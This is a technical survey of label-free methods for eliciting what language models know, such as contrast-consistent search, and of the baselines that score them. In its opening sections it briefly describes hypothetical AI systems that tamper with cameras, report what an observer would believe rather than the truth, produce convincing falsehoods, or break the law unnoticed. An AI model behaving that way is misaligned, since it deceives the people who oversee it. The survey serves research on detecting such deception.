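# Gold-label and weak-supervision baselines as measures of unsupervised elicitation

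## What label-free elicitation is and how it is scored

A large language model is first trained to predict text. Given a passage from a huge collection of writing, it assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (its internal settings) to make the true next token more likely. The result is a base model. To turn it into an assistant such as ChatGPT, a developer normally trains it further on answers that people have written and on people's ratings of its replies. Both are forms of labelling, because people supply the answers or ratings that the model learns from.

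Unsupervised elicitation means trying to get a model to apply knowledge it already has to a task without giving it any labels for that task. The literature runs from contrast-consistent search (CCS) in 2022 to internal coherence maximisation (ICM) in 2025 and the stress tests that followed. Its main papers report success by comparing a method with a baseline. CCS beat asking the model for its answer by about four percentage points on average. On some tasks, ICM matched the same model trained on correct labels, and on others it beat the same model trained on error-prone human labels.

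### Why a model may know more than it says

A base model continues text, and the continuation of a question may not be an answer. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes the base version of GPT-4 as good at producing text like its training data but not ready to follow instructions. Small changes to a prompt can greatly change the output. In an example from *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a base model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but continues it with "1300KM from Spain" if the prompt ends with a stray space. The Llama models used in that paper usually encode a space and the word after it as one token, so in the training text a separate space token came mostly before numbers. The model contains the fact about Paris in both cases, but only the first prompt elicits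 it.

A deeper reason for the gap is that language models are trained to imitate human writing. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) points out that this training rewards a model for representing what is true, because truth helps to predict many texts, but also for repeating a common misconception wherever people would repeat it. The model therefore writes what is probable, whether or not it is true. In this literature, saying that a model "knows" the right answer means only that some simple procedure can recover it from the model's internal computations, whatever the model writes.

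*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) measured the difference on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book or who married a given person. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model, had another language model mark each one right or wrong, and calculated how often a scoring rule ranked a right answer above a wrong one. Some rules used only the probabilities that the model assigns to text. Another was a small classifier that read the model's internal state, and it ranked the answers better in all three models, by a relative margin of 40% on average (57% for Google's Gemma, 14% for Llama). For 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. These models were already trained to follow instructions, so the result carries over to base models only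 by analogy. The classifier was also trained on labelled examples, so the result shows that the internal state contains the information but not that anyone could find it without labels.

Such results need careful controls. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model picked the wrong one of roughly 50 candidates, a classifier on its final layer recovered the right one 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. But *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) finds that when models write their own answers, as in most earlier claims, a baseline using ten features of the visible answer text does as well as classifiers on the hidden state, or better. The same paper includes a task designed to prevent this, in which an ant moves about a grid and the wrong final positions look no different from the right ones. On short paths the internal classifier scored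 0.70 and the model's own output 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. On paths too long for the model to follow, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54, which the paper counts as no hidden knowledge. These results still support the claim that models know more than they say, but the effect is smaller and limited to paths the model can follow.

Elicitation matters partly because people cannot always supply the labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues imagine a future assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, and no reader can tell whether it is safe to run. Training on human labels can then go wrong in two ways. The model may learn to copy people's mistakes, or it may learn to produce whatever people rate highly, including convincing falsehoods. The problem in this form goes back to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. It describes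 an AI guarding a diamond in a vault whose cameras the AI could tamper with. After tampering, the video could look fine to people, but the model that predicted the video must somewhere represent the tampering. Training that model on human answers might produce one that reports what happened or one that reports what a person watching would believe, and the two would give the same answers on every example that people can judge.

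### Prompting, fine-tuning and probes

The simplest way to get an answer from a base model is zero-shot prompting, which uses no worked examples. The researcher writes out a claim, adds something like "Is this claim true?", and compares the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next token. Few-shot prompting puts labeled examples before the question, so that the model has a pattern to continue. Neither method changes the model's weights.

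Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further on labelled examples, after which it gives its verdicts without needing the examples in its prompt. Changing the weights can teach the model new things as well as bring out what it already knew.

A probe uses a model's activations, the list of numbers each layer computes from a text, without changing the model. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and maps the total to a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the statement is true. The formula is p = σ(θ·φ + b), where φ is the activations, θ the weights, b the constant and σ the function that maps the total to between 0 and 1. Finding θ and b normally takes labelled examples. CCS looks for them without labels, by searching for values that give a probability near 1 to either a statement or its negation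 and near 0 to the other. ICM instead has the model label the examples itself, then uses those labels for prompting or fine-tuning.

Prompting, fine-tuning and probing all work with labels from any source. A researcher can fine-tune a model on correct labels, on labels it generated itself or on a smaller model's predictions, and compare the results. The comparison isolates the effect of the labels only if the model, the prompt format and the amount of data stay fixed.

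### What a score can be set against

The lowest reference point is chance, which is 50% on a yes-or-no task with equal numbers of each answer. A method that beats chance has found something correlated with the right answer, but not necessarily the right answer itself. Accuracy is misleading when the numbers are unequal. For example, if 95 of 100 computer commands are harmless, a method that calls every command harmless scores 95%.

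Many probe studies therefore report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose three true statements get scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones get 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement ranks higher in five of the six true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. With a cut-off at 0.5, accuracy on the same statements is 60%. A classifier that gives every example the same score gets an AUROC of 0.5, however unbalanced the classes are. AUROC does not determine where to put the cut-off, so anyone acting on the verdicts must still choose one.

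Zero-shot prompting usually sets the score a method must beat to be worth using. Beating it shows that the method gets more out of the model than prompting alone, but how much that means depends on the quality of the prompt. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), who introduced ICM in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used a highly optimised zero-shot prompt and still found that base models often did no better than random guessing on their three main benchmarks. On tasks like these, beating zero-shot prompting shows little more than that a method does better than chance.

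A stricter floor for probes is the random probe, whose weights are drawn at random and never trained. It can score well above 50%, partly because a random direction through the activations still picks up whatever varies most between examples, which is sometimes close to what the researcher wants. Scoring can also raise its accuracy. A label-free probe sorts statements into two groups without identifying which group is true, so researchers commonly score both readings and keep the better one. Random guessing scored this way on 400 questions would average about 52%. A trained probe that only matches a random one has gained nothing from its training, even if it scores far above chance.

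Weak labels are error-prone labels from a smaller model or from people who find the task hard. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned small models and used their predictions on fresh examples as weak labels. They treat the small model's score as the floor in their metric, performance gap recovered (PGR). Other work uses human labels in a similar way. Beating a model trained on weak labels matters in practice because weak labels may be the only ones available for a hard task. It also suggests that the model's knowledge goes beyond its supervisor's. The result means little if the labels were worse than anyone would accept in practice.

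Gold labels are answers that the researchers treat as correct. The ceiling is the performance of the same model when it is trained or prompted with these labels. Gold labels sometimes differ in reliability. For Alpaca, a dataset of paired chatbot replies, Wen and colleagues used the majority vote of four people as the gold label for testing, while each human label for training came from one person.

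Matching the ceiling shows that correct labels would have added nothing with that set-up, model and number of examples. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues offer the ceiling as an approximation to "everything the strong model knows", but it is a loose one. A few hundred gold labels may leave much of a model's knowledge unelicited, and Shrivastava and colleagues observe that large fine-tuning runs probably teach the model something new. A label-free method could therefore reach a low ceiling without eliciting everything the model knows, or fall short of a high one even after eliciting all of it.

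### The gap recovered

Since a raw score means little without its reference points, researchers often fold the floor and the ceiling into one number:

gap recovered = (method − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In an invented example, zero-shot prompting scores 60% on a task (the floor), the gold-label model scores 80% (the ceiling), and a new method scores 75%. The method has recovered (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75 of the gap. If a better zero-shot prompt raises the floor to 70%, the method still scores 75%, but the gap recovered drops to (75 − 70) / (80 − 70) = 0.5. It also drops to 0.5 if the floor stays at 60% and the ceiling rises to 90%, perhaps because the gold-label model had more data.

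The fraction is negative for a method below the floor and above 1 for a method that beats the ceiling. It is also unstable when the floor and ceiling are close together. With a floor of 78% and a ceiling of 80%, a one-point change in accuracy, which is well within the noise of a small test set, changes the fraction by 0.5. Someone who sees only the fraction cannot tell that the gap is this small.

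Researchers choose the floor and ceiling of the gap to suit their question. Shrivastava and colleagues use zero-shot accuracy or the untrained model as the floor and gold labels as the ceiling. *Automated alignment researchers* (2026) reports "safety headroom closed", which runs from a baseline to perfect performance, which trained models may never reach. Closing 80% of the gap in one paper can therefore be quite a different achievement from closing 80% in another.

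### Grading without an answer key

Researchers want label-free methods for tasks where nobody has correct labels, but they can score these methods only on tasks where correct labels exist. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that their own experiments rely on correct answers for the test set, which a real task beyond human ability would lack. They warn that if someone used such a method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people would not notice, a faulty method could keep giving confident verdicts, and nothing would reveal the fault until something went badly wrong.

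Researchers usually test label-free elicitation on tasks with an answer key, such as school mathematics. They hide the key while the method runs, then use it to score the output. The result transfers to tasks without a key only as far as the two kinds of task are alike, and there is reason to doubt that they are. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues note that today's models were trained on a lot of text by people doing these tasks well, which may make the knowledge artificially easy to elicit. Knowledge that no person has written down might be harder to elicit.

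*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) states the strict rule that label-free methods never see gold answers and that labels serve only to compute the scores. This rule is hard to follow, and researchers have been less strict in practice. Burns, Ye and colleagues chose between the two readings of a CCS probe by keeping whichever had the higher accuracy on the test set, though they also sketch a way to decide without labels. Canavan and colleagues read activations from the layer at which CCS had performed best on their unmodified mathematics dataset. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that they checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development. As a safeguard, they held back their largest model and about half of their language tasks.

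Choosing between two readings requires very little label information, since a handful of examples that people are sure of would settle it. Repeated checking against labels during development relies on them more, because it selects methods that work on tasks with answer keys. Shrivastava and colleagues objected to using labels to stop a run early. When accuracy rises and then collapses, only someone with the labels knows when to stop, so they thought it unfair to report the peak score.

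## Contrast-consistent search: scored between zero-shot prompting and a supervised probe

In December 2022, Burns, Ye and colleagues compared contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that uses no labels, with zero-shot prompting as a lower reference point and a probe trained on correct labels as an upper one. Later studies of unsupervised elicitation mostly kept this arrangement but used different methods as the reference points. CCS relies on the fact that a clear-cut yes-or-no question cannot have both answers. If a model's activations encode whether a statement is true, they should encode opposite truth values for the statement and its negation. Burns and colleagues expected few other features of a text to behave this way, which would make it possible to find truth in the activations without knowing any true statements in advance.

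### From a question to a pair of activations

CCS starts by pairing each question with both possible answers. If the question is whether the review "I loved this movie" is positive or negative, the researchers write the question out twice, once followed by "positive" and once by "negative". These two texts form a contrast pair, x⁺ and x⁻. The researchers then run the model on each text and record its activations at the last token, normally in the final layer. The model does not have to generate an answer.

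The activations for the two texts, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻), differ for two main reasons. The texts end in different words, and one text is true while the other is false. A probe could easily pick up the final word instead of the truth, so the researchers try to remove the word's effect by normalisation. They average the activations of all the x⁺ texts to get μ⁺, do the same for the x⁻ texts to get μ⁻, and subtract:

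φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺

φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Subtracting the average activation of the "positive" endings removes whatever they all have in common. The researchers also rescale the activations, but they found this less important.

### The consistency and confidence losses

CCS uses a linear probe on the normalised activations, p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b), and chooses θ and b to minimise the sum of two penalties, averaged over all the contrast pairs:

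consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could do this by giving 0.5 to everything, so Burns and colleagues added the confidence loss, which is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is near 0. The confidence loss would also fail on its own, because a probe that gave 0 to every text would make it zero.

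Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to x⁺ and 0.2 to x⁻. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. Giving 0.5 to both texts produces a loss of 0.25, and giving 0 to both produces a loss of 1. The lowest loss for a probe that ignores the text is 0.2, which it gets by always answering 0.4. A loss well below 0.2 therefore means that the probe has found a feature that differs systematically between the two halves of the pairs, though that feature need not be truth. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) later proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS loss equally well.

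The researchers run the search ten times from random starting values and keep the run with the lowest loss, which takes no labels. To answer a question, they average the probe's two estimates:

p̃ = ½[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))]

In the example this gives ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, and a value above 0.5 should mean "positive". But a probe that gives 1 to every true text and 0 to every false one has a loss of zero, and so does the same probe with the signs of θ and b reversed, which gives 0 to every true text and 1 to every false one. A CCS probe therefore cannot identify which of its two groups is the true one.

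The confidence loss was meant to rule out the solution in which the probe always outputs 0.5, but it does more than that. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes on Llama 2 7B with each loss removed in turn, using a slightly different, symmetric version of the confidence loss. On five datasets where CCS worked well (87% to 100% accuracy), the confidence loss alone gave 81% to 100%, but the consistency loss alone gave only 60% to 70%. Blocking the all-0.5 solution by other means did not make up the difference. They attribute this to the confidence loss pulling the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. Truth is often one of those directions, because the two texts of a pair are nearly identical apart from the answer. If they are right, CCS works partly because its datasets make truth a salient feature, and the confidence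 loss would lead the probe to the wrong feature where something else is more salient.

Schouten and Bloem also found that on some datasets the result depended on the random start. When they read the activations at the answer token, accuracy on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence may or may not follow from the other, averaged 71% across 30 starts, with a standard deviation of 14 points.

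### Six models, ten datasets

Burns and colleagues tested six models of three kinds. GPT-J continues text from left to right. RoBERTa and DeBERTa learned by filling in masked words. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 read text with an encoder network and write with a decoder network. For these three, the researchers used the activations of whichever network generally gave the lower CCS loss, a choice that again required no labels.

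The ten datasets covered review sentiment, article topics, whether one sentence implies another, story completion, reading comprehension and everyday physical reasoning. The researchers drew 1,000 examples from each (500 from COPA, a small set of cause-and-effect questions), split equally between the two answers. They used 60% for training and 40% for testing, and averaged results over about nine prompts per dataset.

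The researchers reported two versions of the lower baseline, raw and calibrated zero-shot prompting. Many models lean towards one answer whatever the question, so the calibrated version shifts the threshold until the model gives each answer half the time. RoBERTa and DeBERTa cannot easily answer prompts, so the researchers first fine-tuned both on MNLI, a labelled dataset about whether one sentence implies another. For those two models, "zero-shot" therefore means that they were given no labels from the test tasks.

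The ceiling is logistic regression, a linear probe trained with correct labels on the same normalised activations. It suits CCS, which can succeed only if some direction in the activations separates true from false. The supervised probe estimates how well such a direction can separate them. Each probe was trained on at most 600 distinct questions, so more labels might have raised the ceiling.

### Accuracies and the gap recovered

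The accuracies below are percentages averaged over datasets and prompts. The last two columns are calculated from those published figures, which Burns and colleagues did not express as fractions of a gap.

| Model | Raw zero-shot | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Logistic regression | Gap recovered, raw floor | Gap recovered, calibrated floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1 | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 | 10% | −14% |
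| DeBERTa | 68.6 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 | 57% | 22% |
| GPT-J | 53.2 | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 | 34% | 26% |
| T5 | 55.4 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 | 55% | 49% |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 | 41% | 18% |
| **Mean of these five** | **62.8** | **67.2** | **71.2** | **83.7** | **40%** | **24%** |
| T0 (left out of the mean) | 87.9 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 | −396% | undefined |

Using mean accuracies, CCS recovers (71.2 − 67.2) / (83.7 − 67.2), or about 24%, of the gap between calibrated prompting and the supervised probe. It recovers (71.2 − 62.8) / (83.7 − 62.8), or about 40%, of the gap between raw prompting and the probe. Burns and colleagues used calibrated prompting, the stronger baseline, for their main claim of a four-point lead.

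That lead is uneven. CCS does 2.2 points worse than calibrated prompting on RoBERTa and 12.7 points better on T5. Without T5, the average lead across the other four models falls to just under two points. The paper's estimate of the standard error is at most 0.8 points, based on 3,800 separate test examples, so the four-point lead is at least five times the standard error. But this estimate covers only the sampling of test questions, and the average could have been quite different with another choice of five models.

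The researchers left T0 out because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test examples, which gave its prompted answers an unfair advantage. The exclusion seems right, but it greatly affects the result. With T0 included, the six-model means would be about 72.3 for CCS and 71.1 for calibrated prompting, so CCS would lead by little more than a point. The gap recovered is also undefined for T0, because its calibrated floor and its ceiling are both 90.5 and the formula divides by zero.

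The researchers also tried two simpler label-free methods, which use the difference between the two normalised activations in each pair. The first finds the direction in which these differences vary most, and the second finds a direction along which they form two clear clusters. The methods averaged 70.1% and 70.2%, about one point behind CCS, so most of the gain over prompting came from the contrast pairs and the normalisation rather than the CCS loss.

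The table does not include an untrained probe. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, found that untrained probes averaged 75% on some of the easier datasets, and concluded that CCS beat them, though not by a large margin. This 75% is not comparable with the 71.2% above, which includes hard datasets, but it suggests that some of CCS's accuracy above chance does not come from training.

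The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points, against 6.1 for calibrated prompting. For anyone without labels, this may matter as much as the higher average, since they could not measure which prompts work best.

### When the model's own answers get worse

CCS was meant to recover a model's knowledge even when its output is false. Burns and colleagues tested this by starting their prompts with a misleading series of questions and absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This barely affected most models, but UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while its CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

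With the prefix, the share of the gap that CCS recovers on UnifiedQA rises from 18% to 67% (again calculated here, using the supervised probe's 90.1% accuracy with the prefix as the ceiling). Most of that increase comes from the drop in zero-shot accuracy, since CCS itself gained only 1.7 points.

It is also unclear what the prefix did to UnifiedQA. It was meant to make the model imitate the wrong answers while still "knowing" better. But the model behaved much the same when the prefix contained correct answers, and the paper acknowledges that accuracy may have dropped simply because the prompt had become unusual. The robustness of CCS also depends on which activations the probe reads. CCS held up with activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, but with activations from its decoder, which is closer to the written answer, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as it did with prompting.

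Another test made the model's outputs uninformative by using DeBERTa without the MNLI fine-tuning and placing the candidate answer in the middle of the prompt. On Amazon reviews, CCS reached 93.7% accuracy, against 71.6% for calibrated zero-shot prompting. This is good evidence that CCS does more than copy the model's outputs. It is less useful as a measure of how well CCS works, because the researchers designed the task to weaken the zero-shot baseline.

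### Where the labels come in

CCS trains without labels, but the scores above depend on labels in several places. For example, selecting equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions to balance the datasets requires knowing the answers. Calibrated prompting relies directly on this balance because it forces its predictions to split evenly. Raw zero-shot prompting does not use the balance, so calibrated prompting is the fairer lower baseline for CCS.

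The balance of "yes" and "no" answers also matters to the normalisation step in CCS. In an invented example, true texts have the value +1 along the truth direction and false texts have −1. If half the answers are "yes", the averages for the "yes" texts (μ⁺) and the "no" texts (μ⁻) are both 0, and subtracting them changes nothing. If 90% of the answers are "yes", μ⁺ is 0.8 and μ⁻ is −0.8. Subtracting them puts the two texts at +0.2 and −0.2 when the answer is "yes", and at −1.8 and +1.8 when it is "no". The signs are still right, but nine questions in ten now lie close to the boundary, where a little noise can push them across.

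Writing the questions for the two topic datasets required labels. AG News sorts articles into four topics and DBpedia sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, so the researchers offered the model the correct topic and one wrong topic chosen at random. When they measured how few examples CCS needs, they trained on the prompt with the highest zero-shot accuracy, which also can't be identified without labels.

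Burns and colleagues used test accuracy to choose between a probe's two readings, which is the most direct use of test labels. The choice adds little to the score of a probe near chance, but much more when a probe has found a strong feature that runs the wrong way, for example raising its score from 35% to 65%. A prompted answer already has a meaning, and nobody reverses it when it scores below 50%. When scores are averaged over ten datasets, prompting can therefore score below 50% on some of them, but CCS cannot.

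The paper describes a way round this. If CCS puts two statements in opposite groups, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement, and whichever group that statement lands in is the false one. Joining them with "or" gives a true statement, which identifies the true group. Burns and colleagues offered this as possible in principle but did not use it for their scores. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, 2023) took up the idea, using conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised. The research group EleutherAI suggests a simpler compromise for the variance-based method above, which is to choose the direction with labels from the training set, so that the test set plays no part in the decision.

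Whether the logical route works depends on how well a probe handles compound statements. The post *CCS on Compound Sentences* reports tests on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Probes trained on simple answers from Llama 2 70B scored 74.8% on statements joined by "and" but only 63.8% on those joined by "or". Random probes scored 58.4% and 56.4%, and logistic regression with labels scored about 97% on both. Choosing between two readings takes a single decision, so 75% accuracy over many "and" statements would probably be enough, provided the errors are not all in the same direction.

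### What the authors claimed

Burns and colleagues called the work "a proof of concept" that an external source of truth may not be necessary, and listed its remaining gap to supervised logistic regression among the things to improve. They claimed that CCS finds something more general than a quirk of one dataset, because a probe trained on one task often worked on others. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly better than the average for probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

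Collin Burns was even more cautious in a companion post, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, writing that the method still occasionally got random accuracy and seemed less consistent on models like GPT-J, which write from left to right. He also argued that an unsupervised result could carry over to questions people cannot answer, because a method that uses no human feedback does not depend on people's ability to judge the answers.

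That argument covers the probe's training but not its score. Burns worried that a model might represent both what is true and what a person would say is true, and that CCS might find the latter. On sentiment, news topics and everyday reasoning, the two nearly always agree, so a probe for human opinion would be almost as accurate as a probe for truth. The same applies to the logistic regression used as the ceiling. Burns hoped that more consistency conditions, which also need no labels, would separate truth from human opinion.

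## Tests with planted distractions and models trained to err

In 2023, researchers began to test whether CCS probes track truth or some other feature that agrees with it on the test questions. They measured how much of a probe's accuracy came from training. A team at Google DeepMind planted irrelevant words and other people's opinions in the prompts to see whether the probes would track those instead of truth. Another group fine-tuned models to answer wrongly whenever a certain name appeared, and tested whether a probe could still find the right answer.

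### What training adds to a probe

Roger's 75% average for untrained probes in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* comes from experiments on UnifiedQA and GPT-J that used only datasets on which a supervised probe was at least 90% accurate.

This floor is so high because Roger, like Burns and colleagues, kept the better of each probe's two readings, so a probe that scored 25% would count as scoring 75%. This adds only a point or two to pure guessing, but it adds much more to a random probe, because true and false statements lie in different regions of the activations and a random boundary tends to separate them one way or the other.

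CCS recovers a smaller share of the gap when the floor is 75% instead of 50%. A CCS co-author replied under Roger's post that going from 75% to 95% still cuts errors by a factor of five, and doubted that random probes do so well on most models and datasets. That doubt is reasonable, because Roger selected datasets that the models find easy, and it is a good reason to measure random-probe accuracy on each dataset instead of assuming a floor of 50%.

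Researchers also compared the CCS loss with principal component analysis (PCA), a simpler label-free method that follows the direction of greatest variation. In May 2023 Scott Emmons pointed out that PCA had reached roughly 97–98% of CCS's accuracy, so most of that accuracy came from the contrast pairs. Farquhar and colleagues largely agreed after running their own experiments for *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. On Chinchilla, their main model, PCA and a clustering method called k-means did about as well as CCS and varied less between random starts.

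They also compared the predictions of CCS and PCA on each question. If two classifiers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. In every case, CCS and PCA agreed more often than their accuracies would predict if their errors were independent. The researchers concluded from this agreement that the consistency condition does little, since in their view PCA ignores it.

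PCA does not quite ignore it, though, as Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, show with some algebra. Let X and Y be the positions of a pair's two texts along some direction. PCA picks the direction in which X − Y varies most. Normalisation makes X and Y each average zero, so

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

where E is the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the texts lie far from the middle, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. A pair at +1 and −1 contributes 4, and a pair with both texts at +1 contributes nothing. PCA and CCS may therefore agree because they reward much the same thing, a large difference between the two halves of a pair. That explanation is no better for CCS, because nothing in the algebra refers to truth.

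Schouten and Bloem used a similar idea in 2025. They argued that a probe should optimise relative contrast consistency, and rewrote CCS as an eigenproblem, the type of problem PCA solves. Their method has an exact solution, so the result doesn't depend on a random start, and it performed about as well as CCS across a range of datasets.

### Every labelling has a probe with zero loss

Burns and colleagues had also argued from principle that few features besides truth would be consistent across contrast pairs. The two theorems in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* undermine that argument for the CCS loss.

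Theorem 1 starts with any rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q. The rule need not have anything to do with the answer. It could be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest. Now define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence loss is min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The probe's averaged prediction is ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h. A probe that answers questions by counting their letters can therefore have zero loss.

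Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Theorem 2 covers probes with any loss. For any probe p and any rule g, replacing both of p's probabilities with one minus their value, only on the questions where p's verdict differs from g's, produces a new probe. This probe gives the same verdicts as g and has the same loss as p.

Suppose p gives 0.9 to x⁺ and 0.2 to x⁻, so it predicts "positive", but g is "negative". The new probe gives 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency loss is the same for both probes, since (0.9 − 0.8)² = (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.01. The proof uses a symmetric confidence loss, which squares the smallest distance between either probability and 0 or 1. That distance is 0.1 for both probes. The original confidence loss measures only distance from 0, so the change would have lowered it from 0.04 to 0.01.

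The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training finds them. GPT-J's activations contain 4,096 numbers, and the original CCS experiments used at most 600 training questions, or 1,200 texts, so a linear probe could fit almost any pattern of true-or-false verdicts on them. Roger found signs of such overfitting. On new questions, the CCS loss was sometimes above 0.2, which is worse than a probe that ignores the text can achieve. The probes often rated both texts of a pair true, or both false, with high confidence. Their accuracy stayed high because they were usually more confident about the text they had right.

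The probe that training finds depends on the prompt, the model and the optimiser, and Farquhar and colleagues saw no argument that any of these favours truth. They credit Levinstein and Herrmann with a related objection, made earlier in 2023, that CCS sometimes learned features uncorrelated with truth and that consistency alone cannot guarantee a method has identified truth. A person with a thoroughly worked-out false theory can be consistent about every statement and its negation. Theorem 1 goes further because its rule need not resemble anyone's beliefs.

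### Banana, shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds in practice on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model published in 2022, and two versions of T5, one of them trained to follow instructions. They compared default prompts with modified ones, using random probes as the floor and logistic regression trained on correct labels as the ceiling. They scored the ceiling on its own training examples, so it is probably too high, but it does show that a probe could still have found the truth. They reported all 50 random starts of each method, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss.

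The simplest experiment used film reviews from the IMDb dataset, with "Banana" added to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The label-free methods were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones with the default prompts, but their accuracy fell to 50% with the added words. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the last word instead. CCS's results varied with its random initialization, and a substantial number of runs perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts.

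This result puzzled a reader of the discussion post that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues published alongside the paper. Both texts of a pair end in the same word, so a probe that detects "Banana" would give both the same probability and have a high consistency loss. The researchers replied that the probe detects a combination of two features, the added word and the answer. The combined feature is present in banana texts with the answer "positive" and shed texts with the answer "negative", and absent from the other two kinds. It therefore takes opposite values in the two texts of every pair, as the loss requires, and still reveals which word was added. Normalisation removes what all the "positive" texts have in common, but the combined feature survives because only half of them have it.

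A more realistic experiment introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. Each prompt stated, at random, that Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One mention of her view was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and the standard T5, but the effect was clear in the instruction-trained T5 only after several repetitions. The probes may have found a character's beliefs, but the researchers warn that a simpler explanation fits equally well. The probes may only check whether the answer repeats the word Alice used.

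The next experiment left the opinion implicit. The task was to choose a text's topic from two options, and half of the texts were about companies. In the worked examples, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer on company texts while doing well on the others. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer. The instruction-trained T5 did well in all conditions.

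Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this result on three smaller models. On Mistral 7B, most CCS probes chose the right topic, and none consistently gave Alice's answer. The researchers suspect that the smaller model does not represent her opinion as clearly as Chinchilla does. But her opinion did affect the model's output, lowering Mistral's zero-shot accuracy on company texts from 96% to 39%. PCA, which uses no labels, scored 100% on these texts, as its designers had hoped.

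### The wording of the question

A distraction can also come from an ordinary choice of prompt. Farquhar and colleagues tested three prompts on TruthfulQA. The default asked whether an answer was true or false. A "literal" version also told the model to interpret the question literally and avoid common myths, and a "professor" version attributed those instructions to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, the label-free methods, especially PCA and k-means, were more accurate with the literal and professor prompts than with the default. The differences were less systematic on the other models.

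If the probes detected what the model knows, the researchers argue, an instruction to take the question literally should not matter.

Laurito and colleagues found too much variation on TruthfulQA to draw a conclusion, and thought many of its questions ambiguous. They saw a clearer effect on CommonClaim, another set of true and false statements. These are their accuracies on Mistral 7B, in per cent, including those for cluster normalisation, their proposed remedy for distractions:

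| Test | Zero-shot | CCS | CCS, cluster-normalised | PCA | PCA, cluster-normalised | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, random words added | not tested | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| IMDb, Alice's stated opinion | 59 | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| CommonClaim, default prompt | 72 | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 | 81 |
| CommonClaim, literal prompt | 71 | 73 | 74 | 79 | 79 | 81 |
| CommonClaim, professor prompt | 65 | 76 | 76 | 79 | 79 | 81 |

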